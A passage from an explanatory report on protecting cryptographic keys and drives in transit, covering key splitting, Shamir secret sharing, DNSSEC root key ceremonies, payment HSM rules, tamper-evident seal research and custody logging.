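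A machine with no key loaded still needs protection against tampering, because someone could alter it and wait for its owner to load a key. The Navy requires packaging that would reveal tampering. It also has qualified technicians examine a machine before it moves from a place where foreign nationals could have tampered with it to one where that risk is unacceptable. Checking the serial number alone would not detect tampering, because a modified machine keeps its number.

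### Splitting a key in two

Two people with two combinations guard a complete key. Split knowledge goes further by making sure that neither person has one. Take a four-bit key, K = 1011. A real key has 128 bits or more, but the method is the same. The sender draws a random string A, say 0110, and the second part, B, has a 1 wherever K and A differ:

K = 1011
A = 0110
B = K ⊕ A = 1101

The recipient combines the parts in the same way. A ⊕ B = 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011, which is K.

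Someone who steals A learns nothing about K, no matter how much computing power they have. There are 16 possible four-bit keys, and exactly one B would produce each of them from 0110, so all 16 remain as likely as they were before. The same is true of someone who steals B, because A was random.

The protection depends on drawing a new A every time. Suppose the sender reuses A for two keys, K₁ and K₂, and gives both second parts to one custodian. That custodian can combine B₁ and B₂, and A cancels out:

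B₁ ⊕ B₂ = (K₁ ⊕ A) ⊕ (K₂ ⊕ A) = K₁ ⊕ K₂.

The custodian now knows exactly where the two keys differ, and anyone who learns one key can work out the other.

If either part is lost and there is no copy, the key cannot be rebuilt. If one part is stolen, the key is still secret, but the thief needs only the other part to rebuild it, so the owner should replace the key. If a custodian changes one bit of A, the same bit of the rebuilt key changes, and combining the parts does not reveal the change. Operators therefore usually compare a check value, a few digits computed from the whole key, before using the key.

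### Any k of n shares

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that can tolerate lost shares. It splits a key into n shares, any k of which can rebuild the key, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

The simplest case rests on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Let the secret be a number, 11, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The sender picks a random slope from 0 to 16, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 11 + 5x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0. Three people receive the heights at other points:

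f(1) = 16
f(2) = 21, which leaves 4
f(3) = 26, which leaves 9

Suppose the first and third people meet. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line changes by 9 − 16 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, so it rises by 5 at each step. Going back one step from 16 gives the secret, 11. On their own, the first person knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1, and each of the 17 possible secrets fits that point with a different slope. A secret of 0 would need a slope of 16, a secret of 1 a slope of 15, and so on.

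For a higher threshold, the sender uses a curve with more random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

where s is the secret and p is a prime number larger than both s and the number of shares. Any k points (xᵢ, yᵢ) fix the curve, and its height at zero is

s = Σ yᵢ · Π xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) (mod p),

where the product runs over the other shares in the group. With only k − 1 points, exactly one curve fits each possible secret, so the holders can't rule any of them out.

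A higher threshold makes theft harder but increases the chance that the owner can't rebuild the key. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that each share is unavailable one day in ten, independently of the others.

| Scheme | Shares that can be lost | Shares a thief can hold and learn nothing | Chance that the owner can't rebuild the key that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two XOR parts | 0 | 1 | 19% |
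| Any 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Any 3 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Any 5 of 7 | 2 | 4 | 2.6% |

A 2-of-3 scheme protects against the theft of one share as well as two XOR parts do, and it also survives the loss of one share. But more shares mean more ways to collude. In a 3-of-7 scheme, any of 35 groups of three people can rebuild the key without the other four knowing.

If someone steals a single share, the owner has to draw a new curve with the same secret, issue new shares to everyone and destroy the old ones. Giving the share's holder a new point on the same curve doesn't help, because the stolen point still lies on that curve. After the change, the stolen share will combine only with old shares that survive, so if there is doubt about their destruction, the owner should replace the key.

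### The key at the root of the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can check that an answer is genuine. Those signatures ultimately depend on one key for the DNS root. Someone with a copy of the private key could sign false answers that other computers would accept, if he could also deliver them.

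ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has its affiliate PTI manage the root under the name Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). About every three months, staff and outside volunteers use the root key to sign a second key at a ceremony. The company Verisign then uses the second key to sign the root's data every day.

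The root key rarely moves. It sits in HSMs at two facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, and IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy* forbids anyone to use it anywhere else while it is in service. Everything needed to activate the HSMs also stays on site, so volunteers travel to the facilities. Each facility has seven volunteer crypto officers, and any three can activate its HSMs with credentials kept in deposit boxes there. The officers carry the keys to the boxes, which are of little use outside the building. Seven other volunteers hold credentials for disaster recovery, which requires any five of them.

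The staff can't act alone either. *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010) describes the original design, in which a system administrator could pass through the first three security tiers by herself but needed an internal witness to enter the fourth. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) still includes a section on dual occupancy, along with roles for internal, external and staff witnesses.

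Between ceremonies, the HSMs sit in numbered tamper-evident bags. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2017), written for the nonprofit's own similar ceremony, sets out a simple opening check that any company could copy. One person takes the HSM out of the safe and writes its bag and serial numbers in the safe's log. The administrator reads both numbers aloud, and an external witness compares them with the script from the previous ceremony at that site. The root ceremonies include the same kind of comparison. Because IANA publishes the old scripts, a thief who swapped a bag would have to match a public number and couldn't simply alter the log in the safe.

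IANA broadcasts its key ceremonies to the public and admits a few observers in person (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, 2025). For the April 2026 ceremony, it published the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the logs and the signing computer's operating system (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, 2026). Foley (2026), an IANA key manager, announced the records of the February ceremony eight days after it took place.

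These records include mistakes. A crypto officer wrote on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the 57th ceremony was the first in two years with no exceptions to the script. IANA writes out its steps in advance and still departs from them at most ceremonies, so if a company's custody log never shows a departure, its staff may not be recording them.

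#### Replacing the HSMs

The recent replacement of these HSMs shows a drawback of keeping a key from ever leaving its device. In April 2023, IANA learned that the manufacturer would stop making the model it used. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that the private key could not be transferred to another company's device, because the feature that protected it from theft also prevented its owner from moving it. IANA had to create a new key and give operators around the world time to trust it. According to Verisign, IANA had already generated a replacement key in 2023 but had to retire it because of the hardware change.

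Staff generated the new key in Virginia on April 26, 2024, according to the logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024). The plan was to restore the copy California needed from a backup HSM, a device that accepts only encrypted transfers and needs separate credentials to release the key, so it could cross the country without exposing the key to whoever carried it. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024) lists the acceptance tests staff ran on the new HSMs before the California ceremony in July. Under a schedule from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, the new key would take over on October 11, 2026, three and a half years after the manufacturer's news, and the old key would be revoked in January 2027.

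ICANN also accepted two weaker technical protections. The new HSMs use one key to authorize operations and encrypt backups, whereas the old ones used a separate key for each. As a result, the officers' credentials are the same at both sites. To compensate, ICANN relied on the deposit box keys, which still tie each officer to one building.

The old model also had the highest rating under the US standard then in force, while the new one ICANN chose is rated one level below the top of the current standard. The main feature the new model lacks, in ICANN's view, is active tamper monitoring, which can erase the key during a break-in even when the device is switched off. That monitoring needs constant power, and a battery can fail. ICANN argued that its response to a break-in would be the same with either device. This is reasonable if someone notices the break-in, but a device that erased its own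 key would also help if nobody did, so the new arrangement relies more on the safes, cameras and witnesses.

At the root, people working together control entry to the inner room, activate the HSMs, recover a backup and check the bags. The HSM keeps the key inside it and encrypts any copy that leaves. A backup can therefore travel without two trusted people accompanying it, but the recipient still has to check that it is the right device and that nobody has altered it.

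### Payment keys and HSMs

A cash machine encrypts the PIN a customer types, and HSMs at the banks decrypt and re-encrypt it along the way. Two companies that exchange PINs must first share a key. The payment card industry's *PIN Security Requirements* allow them to send the key encrypted, inside a secure device, or in parts.

When a key is sent in parts, each component must be as long as the key. The components travel in separate, numbered tamper-evident packages by different channels, such as two courier companies. The sender gives the recipient the package numbers separately, and the recipient checks them before using the key. Each component has its own custodian, with a designated backup, and nobody may have access to enough components to form the key.

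Each courier can work alone, because neither carries anything useful without the other's package. This is the main difference from the military rules, which require two people to accompany a complete key. Splitting the key means the couriers don't need to trust each other in transit, and it costs less than two plane tickets.

Sending a key as two components in separate packages can still fail to protect it at either end. If both packages arrive on the same morning and a mailroom clerk opens them to see who they are for, the clerk has the whole key, so the rules let only the authorized custodians open them. Both custodians must then meet at the hardware security module (HSM), where each enters one component. The HSM combines the components internally, and neither custodian sees the whole key. A company that wants to send an encrypted drive of model weights to another site could deliver the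 drive's key in the same way.

Payment HSMs usually travel without keys, for the same reason as unkeyed military machines. The shipper can use a trusted courier or trackable tamper-evident packaging. Alternatively, the manufacturer can load a secret token into each device. The equipment that later installs the first key checks for the token, so a counterfeit without it would fail that check. On arrival, staff compare the HSM's serial number with one that the sender provided separately, then inspect and test the device. Spare HSMs also need dual control, because someone could easily swap a spare left in an unlocked cupboard.

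If an HSM has to travel with keys already inside, it must be set up to work only after two people activate it, and whatever they need to activate it must travel by a different route. A thief who stole the HSM would then have the keys but couldn't easily use them.

### Certificate authorities

Someone who copied a certificate authority's signing key could impersonate any website that browsers trusted the authority to vouch for. Auditors use CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019) to assess how these companies protect their keys. An earlier revision added criteria 4.10, on transporting keys, and 4.11, on migrating them.

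The transport criterion covers both the hardware that holds a key and the materials that activate it. Authorized staff prepare them for transport in a secure place, with more than one person taking part, seal them in tamper-evident packaging, and log the event. The second person's role is therefore clearest during packing. In transit, the key's security depends heavily on the packaging and the protections built into the hardware security module (HSM).

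Unlike the payment rules, WebTrust states what a company's controls must achieve and gives examples of controls that could do so. The company writes its own procedure, and the auditor judges whether the procedure is adequate and whether staff followed it. This suits companies with very different equipment, but a new company has no list of steps to copy.

An auditor also has less to examine than in most areas, because a certificate authority may go years without moving a signing key and an annual audit can cover a period with no transport. Staff may then carry out the procedure for the first time on the day the company closes a data center. A rehearsal with an empty HSM would take little effort and would show whether the two people know which numbers to check.

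## How tamper-evident seals and bags work, and how often they fail

Several of the rules for moving keys let a sealed package replace a second person. This works only if the recipient can tell whether anyone has opened the package. Tests and field studies suggest that detecting this is much harder than most users of seals expect.

Most of the evidence comes from Roger Johnston, a physicist who led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) contrasts seals with locks, which delay an intruder, and alarms, which alert people immediately. A seal only leaves evidence of tampering, so it is useless until someone inspects it. Johnston advises against the word "tamper-proof" because a seal that nobody could damage could not show that anyone had tried.

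### What each type of seal keeps

A seal has to change when someone opens it, and it needs an identity that is hard to copy. Otherwise an intruder could replace the damaged seal with a new one. For most seals, the identity is a serial number.

| Type | What should change when someone opens it | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered plastic bag | The closure tears, stretches or shows a hidden mark | Bag number, closure, seams and surfaces |
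| Adhesive label or tape | The film breaks or leaves a pattern on the surface | Number, edges and how firmly it sticks |
| Strap, wire, cable or bolt seal | The loop or the locking part breaks | Number, loop and locking part |
| Passive fiber-optic seal | Cutting the fibers changes the pattern at their ends | A photograph from the day of installation |
| Electronic seal | A circuit or light path breaks, and the seal stores that fact | The reader's result and the seal's physical condition |
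| Enclosure that erases its contents | Sensors trigger the erasure of a secret | Whether the secret is still there |

A bag suits a single drive, but a server has too many openings for one seal. *Security Seals* (2003), a set of US government guidelines for computer systems, calls for seals on the access points of each device. The surface also matters, because tape that works well on cardboard may lift easily from a steel case.

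In the slides *Research on Improving Cargo Security*, Johnston criticized the international standard that uses the label "high security" for seals, because the force needed to pull a seal apart is a poor guide to whether it reveals tampering. He also warned that intruders can go through the wall of a container and repair the hole. An inspector should therefore check every side of a case or bag as well as its closure.

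Inspectors tend to trust an electronic seal's reading even when the seal is visibly damaged. Radio tags, which transmit a serial number to a nearby reader, are useful for counting stock but weak as seals. Johnston's team, which started with no knowledge of these tags, found five ways to defeat them in two weeks with less than $20 in parts.

Enclosures that erase their contents include some HSMs. An intruder can repair a torn label, but can't restore a secret that no longer exists.

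### The full procedure for using seals

Johnston and Garcia argue in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a seal is no better than its "use protocol", by which they mean everything that happens to the seal from purchase to disposal, including the training of the people who inspect it.

The protocol starts with the unused seals, which a company should guard like blank checks because someone with a spare can practice on it, take parts from it or substitute it for a seal already in use. Manufacturers often give away samples, and they may also repeat serial numbers. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011), a study of the seals on New Jersey's voting machines, reports signs that one manufacturer restarted its numbering with every batch, and notes that many would sell any range of numbers a customer asked for. A buyer can require unique numbers in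 the contract. The technician who packs drives shouldn't also control the seal cabinet, and someone should account for every seal, including any spoiled during application.

When staff apply a seal, they should record its number and the serial number of the item inside. They should also photograph the seal closely enough to show its number, edges and position, using the same angle and lighting each time. A second person should watch the item go in and the seal close, because an insider can defeat any seal by leaving the container slightly open or putting the wrong thing inside.

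Different people should apply and remove the seal. According to *Developing Reliable Safeguards Seals for Application, Verification, and Removal* (2017), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, may let a nuclear site's operator apply seals or remove them, but not both.

At the destination, the inspector checks the seal's number against a record that arrived separately, then compares the seal with the photographs and with a genuine unused sample. Johnston found that most inspectors never receive a sample. When his team forged impressions of ancient clay seals, volunteers who inspected the results were wrong nearly a third of the time, although the forgeries were on average 7.5 to 9.5 percent smaller than the originals. That difference is easy to miss without a genuine impression to compare.

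Inspectors also need to practice on seals that other people have attacked, and to learn what ordinary wear looks like. Otherwise they will miss subtle damage or reject every scuffed bag. Some labels reveal tampering only when someone peels them off, so removing the label should be part of the inspection. The company must decide in advance who can refuse a delivery and what happens to the drive then, because without those rules a tired recipient will probably accept a doubtful bag.

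Used seals also need controlled disposal, because a counterfeiter could use their genuine parts. But destroying them immediately would remove evidence that someone might need weeks later. A reasonable compromise is to lock up used bags and labels until the recipient has checked the contents and the time for raising questions has passed, and then shred them.

### The Los Alamos tests

Johnston's team defeated all 79 seal designs covered in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, none of which need power. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, extended the collection to 94 seals, including 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cable seals and three electronic seals. They demonstrated 132 successful attacks, at least one for every seal. The attacks took between three seconds and 125 minutes, with a mean of 4.3 minutes. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco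 (2002) reported in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that 289 attacks had defeated all 198 seals tested.

The largest set covered 244 designs. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, summarizes the fastest attack on each design by one well-practiced person using simple tools.

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the container | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
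| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62¢ | 9¢ |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few difficult seals raise them. Half the designs protected something their users considered critical, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards. None took a sophisticated attack to defeat. The methods included opening a seal without damaging it, hiding the damage, replacing the seal with a copy, and tampering with it before anyone used it.

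The mean attack time fell from 4.3 minutes in the early study to 1.4 minutes in the later one. The early mean includes every successful attack, while the later one includes only the fastest attack on each seal, so the drop doesn't show that seals got worse.

A seal's price barely predicted how long it resisted attack. Across 393 attacks, the correlation was r = 0.10, so a linear fit on price would account for only about 1 percent of the variation in attack time. Each extra dollar was associated with about 0.3 more seconds.

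#### How far the results apply

The measured times include only the attackers' work at the container, not their earlier practice, and becoming proficient often took far longer than devising the attack. The attackers also worked undisturbed, with no courier beside the package. Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned in *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997) that defeating a seal doesn't mean the whole security program has failed.

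The products are also at least twenty years old. Some designs have changed since, though adhesive tapes and plastic straps still work on much the same principles.

An attack counted as a defeat if the inspection normally used for that seal would miss it, so a better inspection might have caught it. Johnston and Garcia graded the 289 attacks in the 2002 set by how thorough an inspection could be and still miss each one. They knew of no way to detect about 15 percent of the attacks, even in a forensic laboratory. The rest left evidence, but finding it could require taking the seal apart.

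The team could rarely measure how often real inspectors would notice tampering, because sponsors seldom paid for blind tests. When tests were run, security managers tended to send their best inspectors, who knew to expect tampering. These conditions probably made seals look better than they are in daily use.

In one brief test with outside inspectors, 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference on seals examined food and drug packages, some of which an undergraduate had quickly opened and reclosed. The experts did no better than chance. Consumer packaging is weaker than a good security bag, but the experts worked on tampering for a living and knew that some of the packages were suspect.

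### Seals on New Jersey voting machines

Appel's study shows what happens when ordinary staff apply and inspect seals. He was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over New Jersey's paperless voting machines. The state intended to rely mainly on seals to protect the machines from altered software.

Poll workers were supposed to cut a numbered seal from each machine's results cartridge on election night and write down the number. In a sample of 50 reports from the February 2008 primary, only half had a seal number in the space provided. That November, Appel's observers watched five polling places close. About half of the workers didn't know what to do with the seals, and at two sites workers left the seals on the floor. Their two hours of training covered how to run an election. The manuals Appel inspected from three counties gave no instructions on checking seals for tampering,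 and the workers had no list of correct numbers to check the seals against.

The state responded by adding more seals. Appel, who had no previous experience defeating seals, worked out how to defeat the new set, and the state replaced it. In court, he removed and reinstalled every replacement seal in less than 45 minutes. The judge wrote that most of them appeared unaltered to her untrained eye.

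The next plan used six kinds of seal in nine places. One kind of label was so delicate that the state's elections director ruined nine in a row before he could apply one. Johnston, who also testified, said he had never seen more than three seals on one system, even in nuclear safeguards. He argued that inspectors can't give each seal enough attention when there are so many.

In February 2010, the judge ordered the state to write a seal protocol, train inspectors and keep proper records of serial numbers. The state missed the July deadline, and in late September it still hadn't chosen the seals.

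Appel was working for one side, and five polling places are a small sample. But the blank forms and the missed deadline don't depend on his skill at opening seals. They are also the more useful findings for a company that moves drives, because it could buy excellent bags and still get half its receiving forms back without a number.

Voting machines are especially hard to protect with seals because they sit for years in warehouses and for days in unlocked halls. Appel thinks seals can work on a container designed for them, for a limited time, against people with limited access, if the institution has good reasons to report problems. A drive in a courier's bag can meet most of these conditions. Reporting is the weak point, because a recipient who rejects a damaged bag delays their own project. Someone whose work doesn't depend on the drive arriving that day should therefore inspect the bag.

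### When the numbers match

More recent field evidence raises doubts about numbered bags even when staff record the numbers. *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2024) examines a September 2024 council election in Vlasikha, a closed military town near Moscow. After the first and second days of the three-day vote, officials at nine polling stations sealed the ballots in numbered bags, publicly logged the numbers and locked the bags in safes overnight.

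Podlazov and Makarov concluded that someone had tampered with at least 11 of the 18 bags. The bag numbers still matched the log because, in their reconstruction, the factory had made pairs of bags with the same number. In most cases the intruders appear to have replaced only the sealing tape, leaving the witnesses' signatures on the bag intact. At one station, they swapped the whole bag and forged the signatures.

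Nobody became suspicious during the vote. The researchers worked out what had happened weeks later by comparing photographs and videos from different days, though some images were too poor to be conclusive. The vote counts at five stations provided separate evidence. Officials there had read out runs of near-identical ballots so long that they had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring naturally.

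Makarov sat on the town's election commission. The authorities rejected the complaints, and police later destroyed, unexamined, the bags they had seized from one station, so the case rests on images and vote counts. Even so, the duplicate numbers are a strong reason not to limit an inspection to reading the number aloud. Good photographs of each seal would have cost almost nothing and could have exposed the substitutions the next morning.

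### Features that nobody can copy

A factory can print the same number on two seals, but it would struggle to reproduce a random pattern of scratches or particles. The IAEA has long used such patterns. Its traditional metal seal is a small cup that closes over the ends of a wire, and inspectors record each seal's unique marking before applying it. To verify a used seal, they had to cut it off and take it back to headquarters in Vienna.

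The agency has since introduced a seal that inspectors can check on site. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes how an inspector takes three reference photographs of the seal's etched pattern when applying it. At the next visit, the inspector photographs the pattern again with the same specialized lens and light, and compares the images. The IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, so avoiding the trip to Vienna saves a lot of work. A company could copy this procedure more easily than it could copy the seal itself.

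*Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a seal from Sandia National Laboratories, another US weapons laboratory, designed to make tampering obvious to the naked eye. The seal is a clear plastic disk filled with randomly scattered colored beads, which give each seal a unique appearance. The beads contain a chemical that turns black when air gets in. Of 83 disks assembled for testing, one darkened by itself and four more darkened when the team inserted the wire. A worse problem was that after three or four months at room temperature, some intact seals had become dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for opened ones. A fresh seal might therefore be acceptable for a two-day shipment, but not for long storage.

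White and colleagues also recommend retiring whole seal designs from time to time, because adversaries can keep exploiting any weakness they find. The IAEA had used its metal cup seal for more than 45 years.

*Unclonable anti-counterfeiting labels based on microlens arrays and luminescent microparticles* (Kumar, Dottermusch and colleagues, 2021) describes labels with cheaper patterns, which a smartphone camera can check under an ordinary LED. The paper extrapolates from 10,000 image comparisons to estimate the chance of accepting a wrong label at about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too rare to measure directly with that many comparisons. The estimate also applies only to counterfeits. Someone who can lift the genuine label and put it back doesn't need to copy it, so a label used as a seal must also break when it moves.

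Quantum seals would reveal tampering because measuring a quantum state usually disturbs it, but they are much further from use. *Quantum-Memory Forensics for Tampered Quantum Seals* (2026) notes that current laboratory quantum memories last tens of minutes, while a shipment takes days.

### Anti-evidence seals

Johnston thinks ordinary seals have a basic design flaw. They must preserve evidence of tampering until the inspection, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or replace the seal. His alternative starts with a secret that indicates nobody has opened the container. Opening the container erases the secret, so an inspector learns of tampering from its absence. Johnston calls this secret "anti-evidence".

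One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and detects light when someone opens the lid. It then calculates a code from the time and a secret key, displays the time and the code, and erases the key. Johnston's simplified example divides the key by the time, drops the fraction, and subtracts 26 repeatedly until the result is between 1 and 26, which corresponds to a letter of the alphabet.

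Suppose the key is 97,216 and an intruder opens the case at 10:30. Then 97,216 ÷ 1030 = 94.38, which becomes 94 and then 16, or P. The recipient opens the case at 14:45 and expects 97,216 ÷ 1445 = 67.28, which becomes 67 and then 15, or O. The display still shows 10:30 and P. To hide the break-in, the intruder would have to make it show 14:45 and O, but the key needed to calculate the letter is gone.

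The real prototype used a more complex formula and two letters, each from a set of 13. That gives 169 possible codes, so the intruder's single guess has a 0.6 percent chance of success. Four bytes of anti-evidence would lower that chance to one in 4.3 billion.

This design also addresses the blank forms in New Jersey. If headquarters knows the correct code and the inspector doesn't, the inspector has to look at the seal to report the code and can't just sign the form.

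The parts for each of the five prototypes cost $5 to $20. Johnston and colleagues described their own security ratings as speculation because none of the designs was finished. If an intruder gets in without triggering a sensor, the secret stays intact. A dead battery looks the same as a break-in. Anyone who knows the key can calculate the right code, so the couriers must not have it, and two people should be present when someone sets the seal.

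### Seals with an escort

The Los Alamos attackers worked undisturbed and needed a median of 43 seconds at the container. Two couriers who keep a bag in view and watch each other don't give anyone that long alone with it. But one restroom break with the bag unwatched would be enough, so the escort has to be continuous.

While two couriers watch the bag, the seal is needed only to reveal tampering during lapses in their attention and to give the recipient a separate check on the couriers themselves. If both couriers are dishonest, they may have all night with the bag, far longer than most seals withstood in the tests. The couriers should therefore have no spare seals and no part in applying or inspecting the one on the bag.

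Organizations with the most to lose already combine people and seals. The U.S. Air Force treats its two-person rule as central to preventing tampering with nuclear weapons. Appel describes an example from the 1890s, when witnesses from every party saw that a ballot box was empty, watched officials seal it, and stayed beside it until the count. Because the parties were rivals, no one had to trust any single witness. Two couriers from the same team provide a weaker check because they aren't rivals. The Los Alamos studies give no figures for sealed packages under escort, so we can only judge roughly how much the combination helps.

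### How much an intact seal proves

An intact seal should make tampering seem less likely, but the size of the change depends on the inspector. Let p be the chance of tampering before the inspection, m the chance that the inspector misses it, and f the chance that the inspector wrongly rejects an untouched package. If the package passes, the chance that someone tampered with it is

pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

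The table uses illustrative values, with tampering in one package out of 1,000 and wrong rejections of 2 percent.

| Inspector | Tampering missed | Chance of tampering if the package passes | Chance of tampering if the inspector rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 23 |
| Average | 50% | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 41 |
| Guessing | 98% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

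The guessing inspector accepts 98 percent of packages whether or not anyone has opened them, so the inspection provides no information. If the 72 experts at the conference are representative, some real inspections provide almost none.

Even the trained inspector raises about 21 alarms per 1,000 packages, and only about one of them is real. After the first dozen false alarms, colleagues will want to accept the next flagged package without investigating. Inspectors need to know what normal wear looks like so they raise fewer false alarms, and a seal that darkens with age makes this harder.

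The result also depends on how attractive the target is. For a drive that a capable state badly wants, the chance of an attempt might be one in ten. If the inspector misses half of all tampering, a package that passes inspection has about a 5 percent chance of having been opened. The same seal would be quite reassuring on a box of office laptops, because an attempt is much less likely.

A seal can reveal only tampering that happens between closing and inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the IAEA uses sealed containers and cameras to avoid repeated counting. If they show no access, the agency can conclude that its earlier count still holds, but any mistake in that count would remain. Similarly, an intact seal would not reveal that a technician had copied a drive before packing it or had packed the wrong one.

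When a seal arrives broken, the recipient usually can't tell why, or whether anyone read the drive. The seal may have caught on a zipper, or someone may have cut it just to cause a delay. The safe response is to keep the drive disconnected, assume that someone has copied it, and ask the sender for a replacement with a new encryption key.

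## Custody records: receipts, inventories and reconciliation

A recipient checking a seal needs a trustworthy record to compare it with. Investigators need the same record when a drive goes missing, because they first have to find out who had it last.

### What to record at each handover

Each handover should produce one log entry that both people sign on the spot. The entry records the item, its serial number, the seal number, the condition of the package, the time, the place and the purpose of the move. It also names who is releasing the item, who is accepting it and the next planned holder.

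The custody record has to describe condition specifically enough for someone else to check later, such as "two-centimeter scuff beside the closure" rather than "good." Naming the next holder in advance lets colleagues notice when a drive has gone to the wrong person or hasn't arrived.

A single entry with one time and two signatures also prevents a gap like the one at the loading dock. All times should be in one time zone. If a drive leaves Virginia at noon and reaches California at 3 p.m., both local time, a six-hour trip would appear in the log to take three hours.

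### A seal number that doesn't match

The log below follows a fictional drive through three handovers. It lists only one person on each side of a handover to keep the table short. Under two-person integrity, both members of each pair would sign.

| Field | First handover | Second handover | Third handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and serial number | Drive D-20715, read from the drive | D-20715, copied from the log; bag sealed | D-20715, copied from the log; bag sealed |
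| Seal number | 48213 | 48213 | **48231** |
| Condition | New bag, no marks | Crease at top left corner | No marks |
| Time (UTC) | Monday 16:10 | Tuesday 02:40 | Tuesday 15:05 |
| Place | Site A, packing room | Site B, vault | Site B, vault |
| Released by | Ruiz, technician | Cole, courier | Haddad, vault custodian |
| Accepted by | Cole, courier | Haddad, vault custodian | Okafor, engineer, refuses to accept |
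| Purpose | Move to Site B | Overnight storage | Installation |
| Next holder | Haddad | Okafor | None until the investigation ends |

Okafor should stop as soon as she sees that the numbers don't match. She doesn't sign for the bag, so Haddad remains responsible for it, and neither of them opens it or corrects the log. They put the closed bag inside a second numbered bag and lock it in a container that neither can open alone. Then they report the mismatch to the security officers at both sites, who can replace the drive's encryption key without waiting to learn the cause.

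Someone who never handled the drive should investigate why the bag numbers, 48213 and 48231, don't match. The last two digits are swapped, so a writing mistake is the obvious explanation, and everyone waiting for the drive will want to accept it. But 48231 could also be a second bag from the same box, because suppliers pack bags in numerical order and the numbers are only 18 apart.

The photograph taken at packing should show whether the number was miswritten or the bag was changed. If it shows 48231, Ruiz wrote the number down wrongly and Haddad probably copied her mistake without reading the bag. The drive may be fine, but Haddad's check was worthless. If the photograph shows 48213, someone has changed the bag. Haddad noted the crease on arrival and it was gone by morning, which suggests the bag was changed during the twelve hours in the vault rather than on the courier's trip, unless Haddad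 invented the crease.

The original entry stays in the log whatever the investigator finds, and a new entry explains the findings. Staff may not overwrite entries, even to correct mistakes, because a thief could use the same permission to overwrite evidence.

### Receipts, tracers, inventories and the register

A transfer receipt shows when responsibility passed from one person to another. In US military freight, the Signature and Tally Record (DD Form 1907) covers the whole route, and each person who takes charge of the shipment signs it. If a crate disappears, the search can start with the last person who signed.

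A receipt helps only if the sender notices when it doesn't come back. The sender should keep a list of outstanding receipts with due dates. When one is late, the sender should send a tracer, an inquiry that follows the shipment forward from the last confirmed holder. The Navy allows five working days for an unkeyed cipher machine, which would be far too long for a courier on a fixed schedule, who counts as late within hours.

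Neither a receipt nor a tracer can reveal a drive that someone took from a shelf without telling anyone. That is the job of the periodic inventory. If a site counted 40 drives last time and has since received 12, sent out 9 and destroyed 5, it should have

40 + 12 − 9 − 5 = 38.

To close the inventory, staff have to match every serial number, reading each from the drive itself. A count of 38 drives is not enough, because one missing drive and one unrecorded drive would cancel out.

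The people taking inventory should check against a list from a central register kept by someone other than the custodian. A custodian who held the only copy could delete the entry for a missing drive, and the check would not reveal the loss.

Communications security (COMSEC) accounting combines receipts, inventories and reconciliation. The Department of Defense's *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988) describes a central office of record that tracks all the material its accounts receive or generate. Each item carries a code that sets the minimum accounting it needs. The central office compares each account's semiannual inventory with its own records and issues a certificate listing any discrepancies.

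Within an account, a user signs a hand receipt to borrow a key from the custodian. The U.S. Army's *Hand-Receipt Holder, User, and Witness Responsibilities*, written for units in Europe in the 1990s, barred users from lending a borrowed item to others without the custodian's written permission. Users counted their material at each shift change, daily, or just before locking the container, depending on the item. A witness also signed the semiannual inventory and the one taken when the custodian changed, which kept a departing custodian from passing a shortage to a successor.

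Army inspectors also checked that inventory dates matched the check sheet on the safe. This is an easy way to catch invented inventories, because staff can't have counted the keys on a day when nobody opened the safe.

The interval between counts determines how long a loss can go unnoticed. If an item is equally likely to vanish at any time, the average delay before a count reveals the loss is half the interval, or about three months for a semiannual inventory and twelve hours for a daily one. The Department of Defense's special access manual provides for an annual inventory, which on its own would mean an average delay of six months. Even frequent counts do not reveal copying, as the Walker case showed.

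#### What NIST requires

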